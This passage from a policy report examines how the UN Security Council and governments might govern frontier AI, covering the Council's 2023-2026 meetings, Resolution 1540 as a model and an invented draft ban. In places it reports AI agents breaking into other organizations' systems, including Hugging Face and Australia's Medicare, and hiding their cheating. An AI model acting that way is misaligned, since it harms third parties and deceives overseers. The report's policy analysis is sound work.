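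The principle also applies only where no prohibition exists, and states already have a duty to prevent serious harm across their borders. How much that duty requires of a government that hosts an AI company is open to dispute.

### Does continued talk amount to permission?

Silence can have legal effects. In 1908 the government of Siam, now Thailand, received French maps that put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side of the border. It did not object for decades, and in 1962 the International Court of Justice held that it had accepted the border shown on the maps. One could similarly argue that governments have known about frontier AI risk since at least July 2026, and that they will have accepted it if they meet every year and never object.

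The comparison fails in an important respect. The maps showed a definite claim, which Siam could accept or reject. No government has told the others that it claims a right to expose their people to a catastrophe, so they have had nothing to accept. They were not silent either, since Pakistan and Bangladesh both objected in Geneva to the way a few states and companies set the rules.

Philosophers have set similar limits on tacit consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons argued that silence counts as consent only if people know they are being asked for it, have a reasonable time and an easy way to object, and would not suffer terribly for objecting. Silence meets these conditions when a chairman asks whether anyone minds moving next week's meeting, but silence at the Dialogue doesn't, because nobody there asked for consent. In 1748, David Hume compared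 people who supposedly consent to a government by staying in the country to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Similarly, a country that rejects frontier AI can't escape the risks created when other countries build it.

The Dialogue does not authorize anything, but it can still do harm by delaying decisions. Suppose villagers meet every summer to discuss a quarry while its owner blasts all year. They haven't given permission, but when the county asks about the blasting, the owner can say the village is already dealing with it. A government that prefers not to regulate its AI companies could use the Dialogue in the same way.

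AI also advances much faster than the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues reported the panel's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. Delegates will meet again in May 2027, ten months after Geneva. At that pace, agents will by then handle tasks about three to six times as long.

The defense of the Dialogue is that states have to talk before they can agree on anything binding. At an event reported on by the Global Network Initiative, the moderator said that such meetings can give direction "while regulation follows". The meetings also let governments new to the subject work out what they want. If a few states drafted a treaty first and then invited the others to sign it, Pakistan's complaint about rules made by others would apply to that treaty too.

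Ozone protection is a good precedent. In 1985, states signed a convention in Vienna that required little more than cooperation and research. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut the main ozone-destroying chemicals by half. A few companies made most of those chemicals, much as a few companies now build frontier AI. But the United States, the largest producer, pushed for the protocol, and its companies expected to sell substitutes. Climate change is a less encouraging precedent. Governments have met almost every year since 1995, but global carbon dioxide emissions are more than 50% above their 1990 level.

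AI currently looks more like the climate case, because the country with the most to give up rejects global governance altogether. The Dialogue can still be useful. The delegates in Vienna set no limits on the chemicals, but they agreed on a procedure for adding them later. The common understandings of 2027 could include a similar procedure for AI, which would probably be more useful than another list of principles.

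## The Security Council's meetings on AI, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council is the one UN body whose decisions every member state has promised to carry out. Between July 2023 and November 2026, it devoted four formal meetings to AI and part of a fifth. It does not appear to have adopted a resolution or agreed statement at any of them.

| Date | Format | Subject | Text adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
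| 18 July 2023 | Briefing, called by the United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security | None |
| 19 December 2024 | Briefing, called by the United States | AI and the maintenance of peace | None |
| 24 September 2025 | Open debate, called by South Korea | AI and peace, including the Council's own role | None |
| 23 September 2026 | Briefing, called by France | Safety of increasingly capable AI | None reported |
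| 24 November 2026 | Open debate | Resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change | None reported |

The format of these meetings partly explains why they produced no text. Council members take turns presiding for a month, and each president usually picks a subject for a high-profile meeting, so one interested government can put AI before the Council. At a briefing, normally only the invited experts and the fifteen members speak, while an open debate lets other UN members speak too. Neither kind of meeting has to end in a decision.

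### The first three meetings

James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, chaired the first meeting. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark briefed the Council and said that governments could not leave AI development to private companies alone.

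The United States called the second meeting, which the United Nations listed as the "signature event" of the American presidency of the Council. Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to chair it. Nine months later, Michael Kratsios of the Trump administration told the third meeting that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

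South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third meeting. Bengio told those present that some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, and that scientists still didn't know how to make such systems reliably follow instructions (automatic transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He wanted governments to invest in ways of verifying what others do with AI, because countries that distrust each other need agreements they can check.

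The members disagreed about whether the Council should address AI. Some thought it had to keep up with technology to prevent threats, while others preferred to discuss AI in the General Assembly and specialized forums, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Russia was particularly worried that the Council would pre-empt talks in other forums on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons.

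The closest the Council has come to an agreed text on AI is a presidential statement of October 2024, drafted by Switzerland. Presidential statements need the agreement of all fifteen members but don't bind anyone. In this one, the members promised to consider scientific advances more systematically, especially those that affect peace and security. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the statement among the Council's documents on AI, though the statement is about science and technology in general.

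Slovenia took a narrower step on 31 December 2025, the last day of its term, by issuing a joint statement on AI and security with France, Denmark and Greece. The other eleven members, including four of the five permanent ones, did not join. The signatories promised to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's work but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributed this caution to the division among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. In September 2026, as the Council prepared its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, members also reportedly had tense talks over how to refer to new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

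### France's case for the Council's remit

France used its presidency in September 2026 to call the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued for involving the Council because of misuse: AI can threaten international security by giving more people access to expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

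But the recent incidents that made the meeting urgent were of another kind. In at least one of them, the July break-in at Hugging Face, no criminal or hostile government had used the technology to attack anyone. The UN's scientific panel had examined that break-in in its brief two days before the meeting. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident, in May, at RubyGems, a service where programmers share code. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organizations' real systems during similar tests.

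France's argument therefore fits the misuse of frontier AI better than the loss of control over it. The Council has long treated the spread of dangerous weapons as part of its job, and AI that teaches people to make such weapons is closely related. An AI agent that attacks a company because of how another company trained it looks more like an industrial accident. But the Charter does not limit threats to the peace to deliberate attacks, and in 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat. A serious enough loss of control could plausibly qualify too.

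The Council may discuss a situation without finding that it threatens the peace, so France did not need such a finding to hold the meeting on 23 September, and nobody made one. The meeting showed that members were willing to talk about frontier AI risk, but it set no precedent for regulating it.

### What the four briefers said

Bengio spoke first, then Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face appeared by video. France had also invited two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026), but neither was among the four briefers.

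Bengio said that agents built by leading companies had done things that would be crimes if a person did them, and had changed their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behavior. He also rejected the companies' excuse that competition traps them. Stanciuc quoted him as saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

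Bengio wanted a shared definition of an AI incident, a common system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for licensing frontier AI. These September proposals are hard to reconcile with his refusal in July to make recommendations, though he may have meant them as his own views. But he came to the Council as the panel's co-chair, so a government that disliked the proposals could now more easily dismiss the panel's evidence as advocacy.

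*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Altman as saying that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, this would rule out every frontier model, including OpenAI's, since nobody can show that the risk is zero. Altman also gave a weaker, practical test, which is that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. A strong case could still be wrong, and somebody has to judge whether it is strong enough. If each company judges its own case, Altman's rule is a promise by OpenAI about its own conduct.

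He asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. He also wanted fast incident reports and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to warn one another. He said the standards should not protect established companies from new competitors. Market leaders that ask for regulation are often suspected of seeking such protection.

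Amodei went further into what states might agree on. According to Xinhua, he proposed:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- ways for states to assess what frontier models can do and to verify one another's commitments;
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security.

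The ban on biological weapons would be easy to agree on because most of it already exists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing such weapons by any means, so an AI version would add little unless it also required states to regulate their AI companies, for example by making the companies test whether a model helps people build such weapons. Verification would add more, since the convention has no inspectors, but states are also most likely to disagree about it.

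Delangue was the only one of the three executives whose company had been the victim. He said that Hugging Face had used AI to defend itself, and had chosen a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). This complicates the case for stricter safeguards, because a safeguard that stops an attacker may also stop a defender. Delangue wanted companies to be required to share the full records of what their agents did, which would have helped with the July attack. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He proposed more open-source AI, which would spread power more widely but would also benefit Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open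 models.

### The five permanent members

The United States took the clearest position. Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation quoted him, and that worries about control were no reason to pause development. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that proposals for international oversight of AI were a "globalist scheme". In June 2026, State Department official Jacob Helberg said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to coordinating with other countries on some security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

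China wanted cooperation that gave equal attention to development and security. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that made others take sides, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He promoted open-source models, which is how China's leading companies compete with American ones. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That position falls far short of agreeing to foreign inspections of Chinese laboratories, but it leaves room for negotiation.

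Russia's deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of what AI does and that each state should decide on those controls for itself. He wanted international dialogue to be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. Russia was not consistent about consensus, since two months later it won the Second Committee's approval for its own draft on AI governance by a divided vote.

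Britain and France both wanted common rules, but not necessarily from the same body. For France, Barrot said companies should not develop AI faster than people can understand, assess and control its risks, and he urged states to write rules together within the UN. He compared the present to the start of the atomic age. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the companies' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right". He wanted a single set of global standards and said Britain would pursue them when it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. A G20 standard could cover both American and Chinese developers, but most UN members would have no seat in the negotiations.

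Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the White House and its allies as isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. On international control, the United States was less isolated than that suggests, because Russia also wanted decisions to be made nationally. Before the session, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China joined them. Support for common rules was therefore much broader than support for a body that could impose them on an unwilling state. Within the Council, the United States could defeat a binding text on its own.

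### The American–Chinese arrangement on incidents

In the same month, the United States and China reached what the Center on International Cooperation called a "narrow" deal on AI incidents. The two presidents had been due to discuss AI when they met in New York days after the Council's briefing. The deal fits American policy because it requires no international body and gives no third state a vote.

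Whether such a deal is more legitimate than a Council decision depends on what it does. Two governments that agree to share warnings need nobody else's permission, because they place no duty on anyone else. A treaty generally binds only the states that accept it, whereas a Council decision binds 193 states, 178 of which have no vote on it, and so needs a much stronger justification.

The Council has some claim to represent humanity. Every UN member accepted the Charter, and the General Assembly elects ten of the Council's fifteen members by a two-thirds vote. But the fifteen states on the Council in 2026 had only about 2.5 billion people between them, or just over 30% of humanity. The United States and China alone have 21% of humanity. India has no seat, and the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, as the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* complained.

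The two-country deal is also more practical, because Washington and Beijing have authority over most of the leading developers and can act on what they promise. Rivals particularly need communication channels, since a government that sees a foreign AI agent in its networks may mistake an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They didn't need the approval of the other nuclear powers, even though an accidental war would have killed people in many countries outside the agreement.

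Still, a channel between two governments does little by itself for a third country. After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, states had negotiated a convention requiring governments to tell other countries about nuclear accidents that might affect them. A similar duty for AI would have helped Australia more than an arrangement between the United States and China, even if both had kept to it reliably.

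The balance changes if the two powers go beyond warnings and agree to tolerate each other's training runs up to some level of danger. They would then be deciding how much risk the other 79% of humanity should bear, with no procedure through which anyone else could object. Buchanan and Keohane's point that weak states have most to fear from what strong states do outside institutions applies directly here. A Council decision permitting the same risk would still lack the consent of most of the people in danger, but it would have a better claim to legitimacy, because seven other members would have to vote for it and the other three permanent members could veto it.

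### Company heads ask governments to decide

Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that "governments accountable to the people they serve" should shape them. Amodei said managing the risks was too big a task for any one company. Both would have to obey the resulting rules, so their statements weaken the argument that only outsiders who misunderstand the technology want to regulate it.

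A company's warning that its product could end civilization is weaker evidence of the danger than it may seem, because it also advertises how powerful the product is. A large company may also gain from new rules, which can be cheaper for it to follow than for a small one. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic had the best record in the industry for preventing these risks, a safety claim that also helps sell its products. The incidents themselves are better evidence, because other people could examine what the agents had done.

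The request also gave the Council no new authority, because a company's wish for regulation cannot replace the consent of the public. ABC News reported that both men wanted countries to set safeguards through the Security Council, but their main proposals were standards, tests and reporting systems that states could agree on in any forum. Altman's phrase about accountable governments describes the American Congress better than the Council, where China and Russia have vetoes and no electorate can remove anyone for a bad decision.

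The request might also become an excuse. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had supported slowing down development shortly before the meeting, and that both released new models within the following week. An executive can sincerely want a rule for everyone while continuing to compete, because if one careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take its place. But Altman and Amodei also said that they would slow down on their own when necessary. In doing so they conceded much of Bengio's point, since a company that can stop without a rule remains responsible for what it releases while governments argue.

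### Who got to speak

The Council heard from the heads of two companies that create frontier AI risk before any of its members spoke. The procedural objection to this is weak, because briefers usually speak first so that members can respond to them, and diplomats who must judge a technology also need to question the people who build it. In addition, the first speaker was an independent scientist, and the fourth led a company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

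The choice of briefers is a more serious matter, because all four were scientists or executives from the technology sector in North America or Europe, and none was there to speak for a public that had been harmed. While the Council was meeting, Prime Minister Albanese was telling reporters elsewhere in New York about the Medicare hack. Australia had no seat on the Council, but Article 31 of the Charter lets a state without one join a discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers that its interests are "specially affected". A state whose public systems an AI agent has broken into would have a good case for taking part.

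Some elected members spoke for countries that build no frontier models. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned against letting the cost of hesitation "become tomorrow's catastrophe". But ten elected members cannot relay the concerns of everyone outside the Council. Limiting talks to governments, as Russia insists, would solve only half the problem, because it would exclude the companies without including the people at risk.

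The next meeting, on 24 November 2026, was open to states outside the Council, but its subject was conflict resolution. Guterres told the members that "killer robots must have no place in our future", Global Issues reported. He also spoke about disinformation and the competition for minerals. He repeated his call from Barbados for a framework on AI risk and said that most states had little say in the technologies that would shape their futures, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). So the wider membership could speak when frontier AI was one subject among many, but generally not at the briefing devoted to it. An open debate on frontier AI safety would correct that. No permanent member could veto it, because adding a subject to the agenda is a procedural decision that needs only nine votes.

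## Resolution 1540: could the Security Council ban dangerous AI, and who could veto it

The Security Council has only talked about frontier AI, but it has ordered every state to change its laws on two other subjects. Resolution 1373 (2001) dealt with terrorism, and resolution 1540 (2004) dealt with the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and smugglers. A Council ban on dangerous AI would probably look much like resolution 1540. All five permanent members voted for that resolution, but they had to give up very little, whereas at least two of them would have to give up a great deal under a ban on frontier AI.

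### From single conflicts to general law

Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, argued that the Council's new activities in the 1990s, such as setting up war crimes tribunals and drawing borders, all concerned a conflict in a particular territory. By contrast, Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, named no country and set no end date. It ordered all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge.

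The United States wanted something similar for weapons of mass destruction. Existing treaties mostly restricted what governments themselves could do and covered private smugglers less. This gap became embarrassing in early 2004, when Pakistan admitted that A. Q. Khan, the father of its nuclear program, had taken part in a network that sold nuclear parts to Libya and North Korea, as RFE/RL reported. The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004).

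In the preamble to the UN Security Council's *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), the members affirmed that the spread of these weapons is a threat to international peace and security. This finding let them lay down binding rules under Chapter VII, as Chatham House explained in a legal briefing. The Council then decided that every state must:

1. give no support to non-state actors that try to get or use such weapons;
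2. pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, moving or using them;
3. keep control of dangerous materials at home, with accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls backed by penalties.

The Council also created a committee of all its members to monitor how states carry out the resolution. But the resolution only "calls upon" states to report to the committee, so a state that never reports has not clearly broken a duty.

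Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, which matters a great deal for AI, covers any person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A laboratory that makes warheads for the American or Chinese government acts under lawful authority, so the resolution does not apply to it. The permanent members therefore kept their own weapons while banning those of non-state actors. Germany and others complained during the negotiations that the first draft did not mention disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association. The final text mentions it only in the preamble.

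### Twenty-two years of reports

By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the UN 1540 Committee a first report, and 157 had named an official for it to contact, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The committee counted 539 reports in all, but only two states had sent anything further in the year it described.

What states have done is much harder to establish. The committee records their laws in tables called matrices. By 2022, 56% of the fields had entries, about six percentage points more than in 2016 (Stimson Center, 2024). That figure doesn't measure whether the laws work, and the committee warns in its *1540 Matrices* that they are "not a tool for measuring compliance". No terrorist group has acquired a nuclear weapon since 2004, but none had before either, so this is weak evidence of the resolution's effect.

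The committee is weak in other ways. In March 2026 it had six of its nine experts, and it had no chair because Council members were still arguing over who should lead the Council's committees. The experts need the committee's approval for their proposals, and any one member can block it. In November 2025 the United States complained that a single member had kept the experts from attending regional meetings, while Russia accused others of trying to expand the experts' mandate.

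So the Council could get nearly every government to respond to a general law, and many to legislate, without punishing anyone. But this took two decades, and AI developers would keep developing their systems in that time.

### Fifteen states and a law for everyone

Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, led the opposition. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes was not the right one to oversee non-proliferation or disarmament. Pakistan had other reasons to dislike the draft after the Khan affair, but Akram's argument doesn't depend on them. India, which had about a sixth of the world's people but no seat on the Council, was also alarmed. The *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (2004) described the draft as a further step in a process that India had begun in the General Assembly, where every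 state has a vote.

The best-known legal treatment of the complaint is *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), by the lawyer Stefan Talmon. He noted that calling the Council a legislator was revolutionary, because lawyers had long agreed that the international system has no legislature. States normally make law by treaty, and a state that dislikes a treaty can stay out. Talmon considers a Council resolution legislation if the duties it imposes are general and abstract, meaning that they apply to all states and to an indefinite number of future cases. He thought the Charter allows the Council to make such law, but only against a threat to the peace and only as far as the threat requires.

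The resolution's defenders could point out that the Council adopted it unanimously, with Pakistan voting in favor. In its explanation of vote, *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the Pakistan Mission to the UN still maintained that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". But the sponsors had revised the draft three times and assured Pakistan that they were filling a gap in the law and leaving the details to each state. Still, a unanimous vote of the Council's fifteen members can't show that the other 176 states then in the UN agreed.

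They did get a hearing on 22 April 2004, when the Council held an open debate with about 50 speakers, according to UN News' *Threats from non-state users of WMDs discussed in UN Security Council* (2004). But Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, recorded that the American draft had circulated among the five permanent members for months, starting in December, before anyone else could discuss it. Most of the world then had six days between the debate and the vote, so other governments were consulted but had little chance to change the basic design.

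Urgency is the better defense. USINFO's *U.S. Urges Adoption of Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) reported that the American ambassador, James Cunningham, called a resolution the quickest way to keep these weapons from terrorists. He was right about the speed, because states had been negotiating a convention on nuclear terrorism since 1998 and finished it only in 2005. But urgency justifies only a stopgap until states can agree on a treaty, and the duties in resolution 1540 have no expiry date.

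The argument from urgency is stronger for AI because the systems change within months. That pace also gives the Council more reason to make any rule temporary, since a rule written for this year's systems may be useless or harmful three years later.

### A draft resolution on AI

Resolution 1540 may already cover a small part of frontier AI risk. It requires states to control technology that is on their own control lists and could help someone design a biological weapon. A government that listed an AI model for that reason would arguably have to control it under the resolution. A US rule listed the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it in May. Loss of control over an AI system falls outside the resolution unless the system uses such weapons.

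Suppose, then, that an elected member put forward this invented draft:

1. The Council *determines* that the misuse of the most capable AI systems, and the loss of human control over them, threaten international peace and security.
2. Acting under Chapter VII, it *decides* that all states shall prohibit anyone under their jurisdiction, including their own agencies, from training an AI system with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, unless independent evaluators have found strong evidence that the system will be safe.
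3. It *decides* that all states shall punish violations and stop exports of chips for prohibited training.
4. It *decides* to set up a committee to define the evidence and review the threshold every year.
5. It *decides* that these duties shall end after three years unless the Council renews them.

The threshold is a hundred times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The evidence would have to come from smaller models and the developer's plans, since nobody can test a model before it exists. The effect of paragraph 2 would range from a ban, if the committee demanded proof of safety, to almost nothing, if it accepted a developer's assurances.

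*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that closely resembles this draft. Under Article I, each party would prohibit the development of superintelligence on its territory. Because states could refuse to join the treaty, it would deny those that did access to AI chips. A Council resolution would not need such a clause, since it would bind every UN member from the start.

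**Finding a threat.** The Council can probably make the finding in paragraph 1. In 2004 it found that a general danger was a threat to the peace, without naming a state or an attack. Article 39 does not require a probability, so the Council could make the finding even though the UN's scientific panel found no reliable estimate of the chance of extinction. In the *Tadić* case of 1995, judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the Council has wide but not unlimited discretion. Still, the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) argues that the implications of AI for Article 39 "remain underdeveloped", and that the permanent members lack the consensus to create a new agenda item or subsidiary body for AI. The difficulty is political, because the finding needs the same votes as the ban.

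**The vote.** The draft needs nine votes in favor and no negative vote from a permanent member.

| Vote | Result | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|
| 14 in favor, 1 permanent member against | Fails | Nobody |
| 9 in favor, 6 abstaining | Passes | All 193 members |
| All five permanent members sponsor it | Passes if at least 4 elected members agree | All 193 members |

If a permanent member cast the only vote against a draft, the draft would fail and the fourteen supporters would have no duty under it, though they could still pass the same rule at home. If the only opponent were an elected member such as Pakistan, the draft would pass and Pakistan would have to obey it.

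In the second case, all five permanent members could abstain. This nearly happened in December 1973, when the ten elected members adopted resolution 344, on a Middle East peace conference, while four permanent members abstained and China did not take part. On the Council of 2026, the nine least populous elected members had a combined population of about 215 million, and they could have bound the other 97% of humanity if the permanent members had abstained. But a permanent member that meant to defy the ban would be unlikely to abstain, because voting against it would free that member from the duty to comply. Abstention by the United States or China would therefore suggest that it could accept the ban.

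Joint sponsorship would create the same legal duties and make compliance far more likely. The five permanent members might want to exempt their own government laboratories, as they left their own arsenals out of resolution 1540. Such an exemption would give five states a privilege under a rule meant for safety. The ten elected members would have some power to bargain against it, because any seven of them could still defeat the draft by abstaining.

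A ban modeled on Resolution 1540 would require every state to pass a law, including the great majority with no company able to train a model covered by the ban. This would stop a developer from moving to a country without rules. The record of Resolution 1540 suggests that many governments would be slow to act, but the few that host the largest developers and data centers or make the chips matter far more than the rest. The weakness is that a permanent member could vote for the ban, break it, and then veto the new decision the Council would need to impose sanctions.

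### Two Russian vetoes

The Security Council has recognized unfamiliar kinds of threats before, including AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19. However, two draft resolutions that Russia vetoed are better evidence of what would happen to a rule on AI.

On 13 December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change and security from Ireland and Niger, which had 113 sponsors. Twelve Council members voted for it, India also voted against it, and China abstained. The draft, which asked no state to cut emissions, would have requested a report from the Secretary-General within two years and asked him to include climate risks in the UN's work on preventing conflict, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021).

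Russia objected mainly to where these requests might lead. Its deputy ambassador had warned that bringing climate to the Council and trying to use Chapter VII "might be very dangerous". In nearly identical letters, China, India and Russia argued that science had not clearly shown climate change to be a security matter, and that a body with "limited participation" should not impose its view on everyone else. India's ambassador said the Council neither works by consensus nor reflects the interests of developing countries, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*.

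Opponents of an AI rule could reuse each of these arguments. The one about participation is the most serious, though it is somewhat inconsistent with a veto that let one state overrule twelve members and 113 sponsors.

The second draft, from the United States and Japan, concerned weapons in space. Russia vetoed it on 24 April 2024, with 13 members in favor and China abstaining. The draft would have affirmed that parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 must not put nuclear weapons in orbit, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever Resolution on Arms Race*. Russia had been a party to that treaty from the beginning, so the affirmation would have added no new ban. The draft was still aimed at a suspected weapons program, and Kuramitsu (2024) reported in *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty* that the veto deepened fears that Russia was developing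 a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

The next month, Russia presented its own draft against all weapons in space. It failed with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention, UN News reported in *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council*. The United States, Britain and France voted no, but these were not vetoes. A permanent member's negative vote counts as a veto only if the draft has at least nine votes in favor, as the Kyiv Post explained.

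The two vetoes show that a permanent member may block a text that barely burdens it, either because it fears the precedent or because it suspects the text is aimed at it. The hypothetical draft on AI would also impose heavy burdens. But both vetoes came from one government, the second during its war in Ukraine, so they don't prove that every new subject will fail.

Votes can change, however. In 2020 Germany dropped an earlier climate draft because China, Russia and the United States resisted it. A year later, under a new president, the United States voted for a similar draft and criticized Russia for stopping it. Given what Kratsios told the Council in September 2026, the United States would almost certainly veto the AI draft now, but a later administration might vote differently after a serious accident.

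### Risks that a permanent member wants to take

Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Council could still ban other states from developing dangerous AI, unless a permanent member insisted on letting an ally develop it. It could extend the ban to the permanent members only if none of them insisted on developing such AI themselves.

If the Council fails to agree on AI, companies may keep building it, so a permanent member that wants to take the risk can veto a ban no matter how many other governments object.

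The usual defense of the veto is that it stops the Council from making decisions that nobody could enforce. The great powers made a version of this argument at San Francisco in June 1945, when they said they could not be expected to take on duties to keep the peace because of decisions they had not agreed to. If the United States or China refused to obey an order, trying to enforce it might start a war, and failing to try would make the Council look powerless. Russia's ambassador made a broader claim after the climate vote, calling the veto "a key piece of insurance" for the Council's work.

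The defense of the veto is convincing when it concerns armed force against a nuclear power. It doesn't fit the two Russian vetoes, since the climate draft contained nothing to enforce against Russia, and the space draft restated a duty Russia already had. The defense also conflates forbidding with enforcing. A ban the American government rejected might still influence investors, engineers and foreign customers. Other states would also have some leverage without using force, because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory AI needs.

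But such pressure has limits, because the United States could retaliate against the Netherlands and South Korea, which both depend on it for defense, and a ban that the largest developer ignored might mainly slow down its more law-abiding competitors. So the veto prevents some futile decisions on AI. It would be easier to defend if it applied only to decisions to use force and not to decisions that create duties. That change would require a Charter amendment, which any permanent member can block.

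### Could the Council permit a risk?

The Council has authorized dangerous acts. In resolution 678 (1990), it allowed states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait from Iraq, which exempted them from the Charter's general prohibition on force. It has also shielded people from legal consequences. In 2002, under American pressure, it asked the International Criminal Court to hold off for a year on any case against peacekeepers from states that had not joined the court. The Council renewed the request once, and the United States gave up seeking another renewal in 2004, after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public.

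With AI, the Council would first have to create a ban, as in the invented draft, and could then permit training runs that met the conditions. It might also try to relieve states of their duty to prevent serious cross-border harm by relying on Article 103 of the Charter, under which Charter obligations prevail over those in other agreements. That would be a true authorization of frontier AI risk, but its legality would be very doubtful, because Article 103 covers *obligations*, and a state that is merely permitted to take a risk has no obligation to take it.

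If the committee decided on permits as the 1540 Committee makes its decisions, by the absence of objections, any one of its fifteen members could refuse a permit. The United States could stop a Chinese laboratory's training run, and China could stop an American one. That might be very safe, but the refusals would have more to do with rivalry than with evidence. If the ban had no expiry date, any permanent member could also keep it in place by vetoing its repeal. The draft's three-year limit avoids this, but it lets any permanent member end the ban by vetoing its renewal.

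### The Kadi litigation

In October 2001 a Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. Every state had to freeze his money, and the EU did so by regulation. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. He sued in the EU's courts and lost at first, but in September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him. It held that the EU had violated his rights to defend himself, to effective judicial review and to property.

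Gordon, in *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy*, took the European rulings as support for the view that the Council had overreached. The judges in *Kadi* reviewed only the EU's regulation and said that they were not ruling on the Council's resolution. But they would not let the EU carry out the Council's order without protecting Kadi's rights, so the distinction made little practical difference to him. The Council responded in December 2009 by creating an ombudsperson's office to examine requests for removal from the list, and its committee removed Kadi in 2012.

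The AI draft would raise fewer difficulties of this kind, because it sets a general rule and contains no accusations. More would arise if the committee started to blacklist particular engineers or companies. Those listed should then be able to see the evidence against them and appeal to someone independent.

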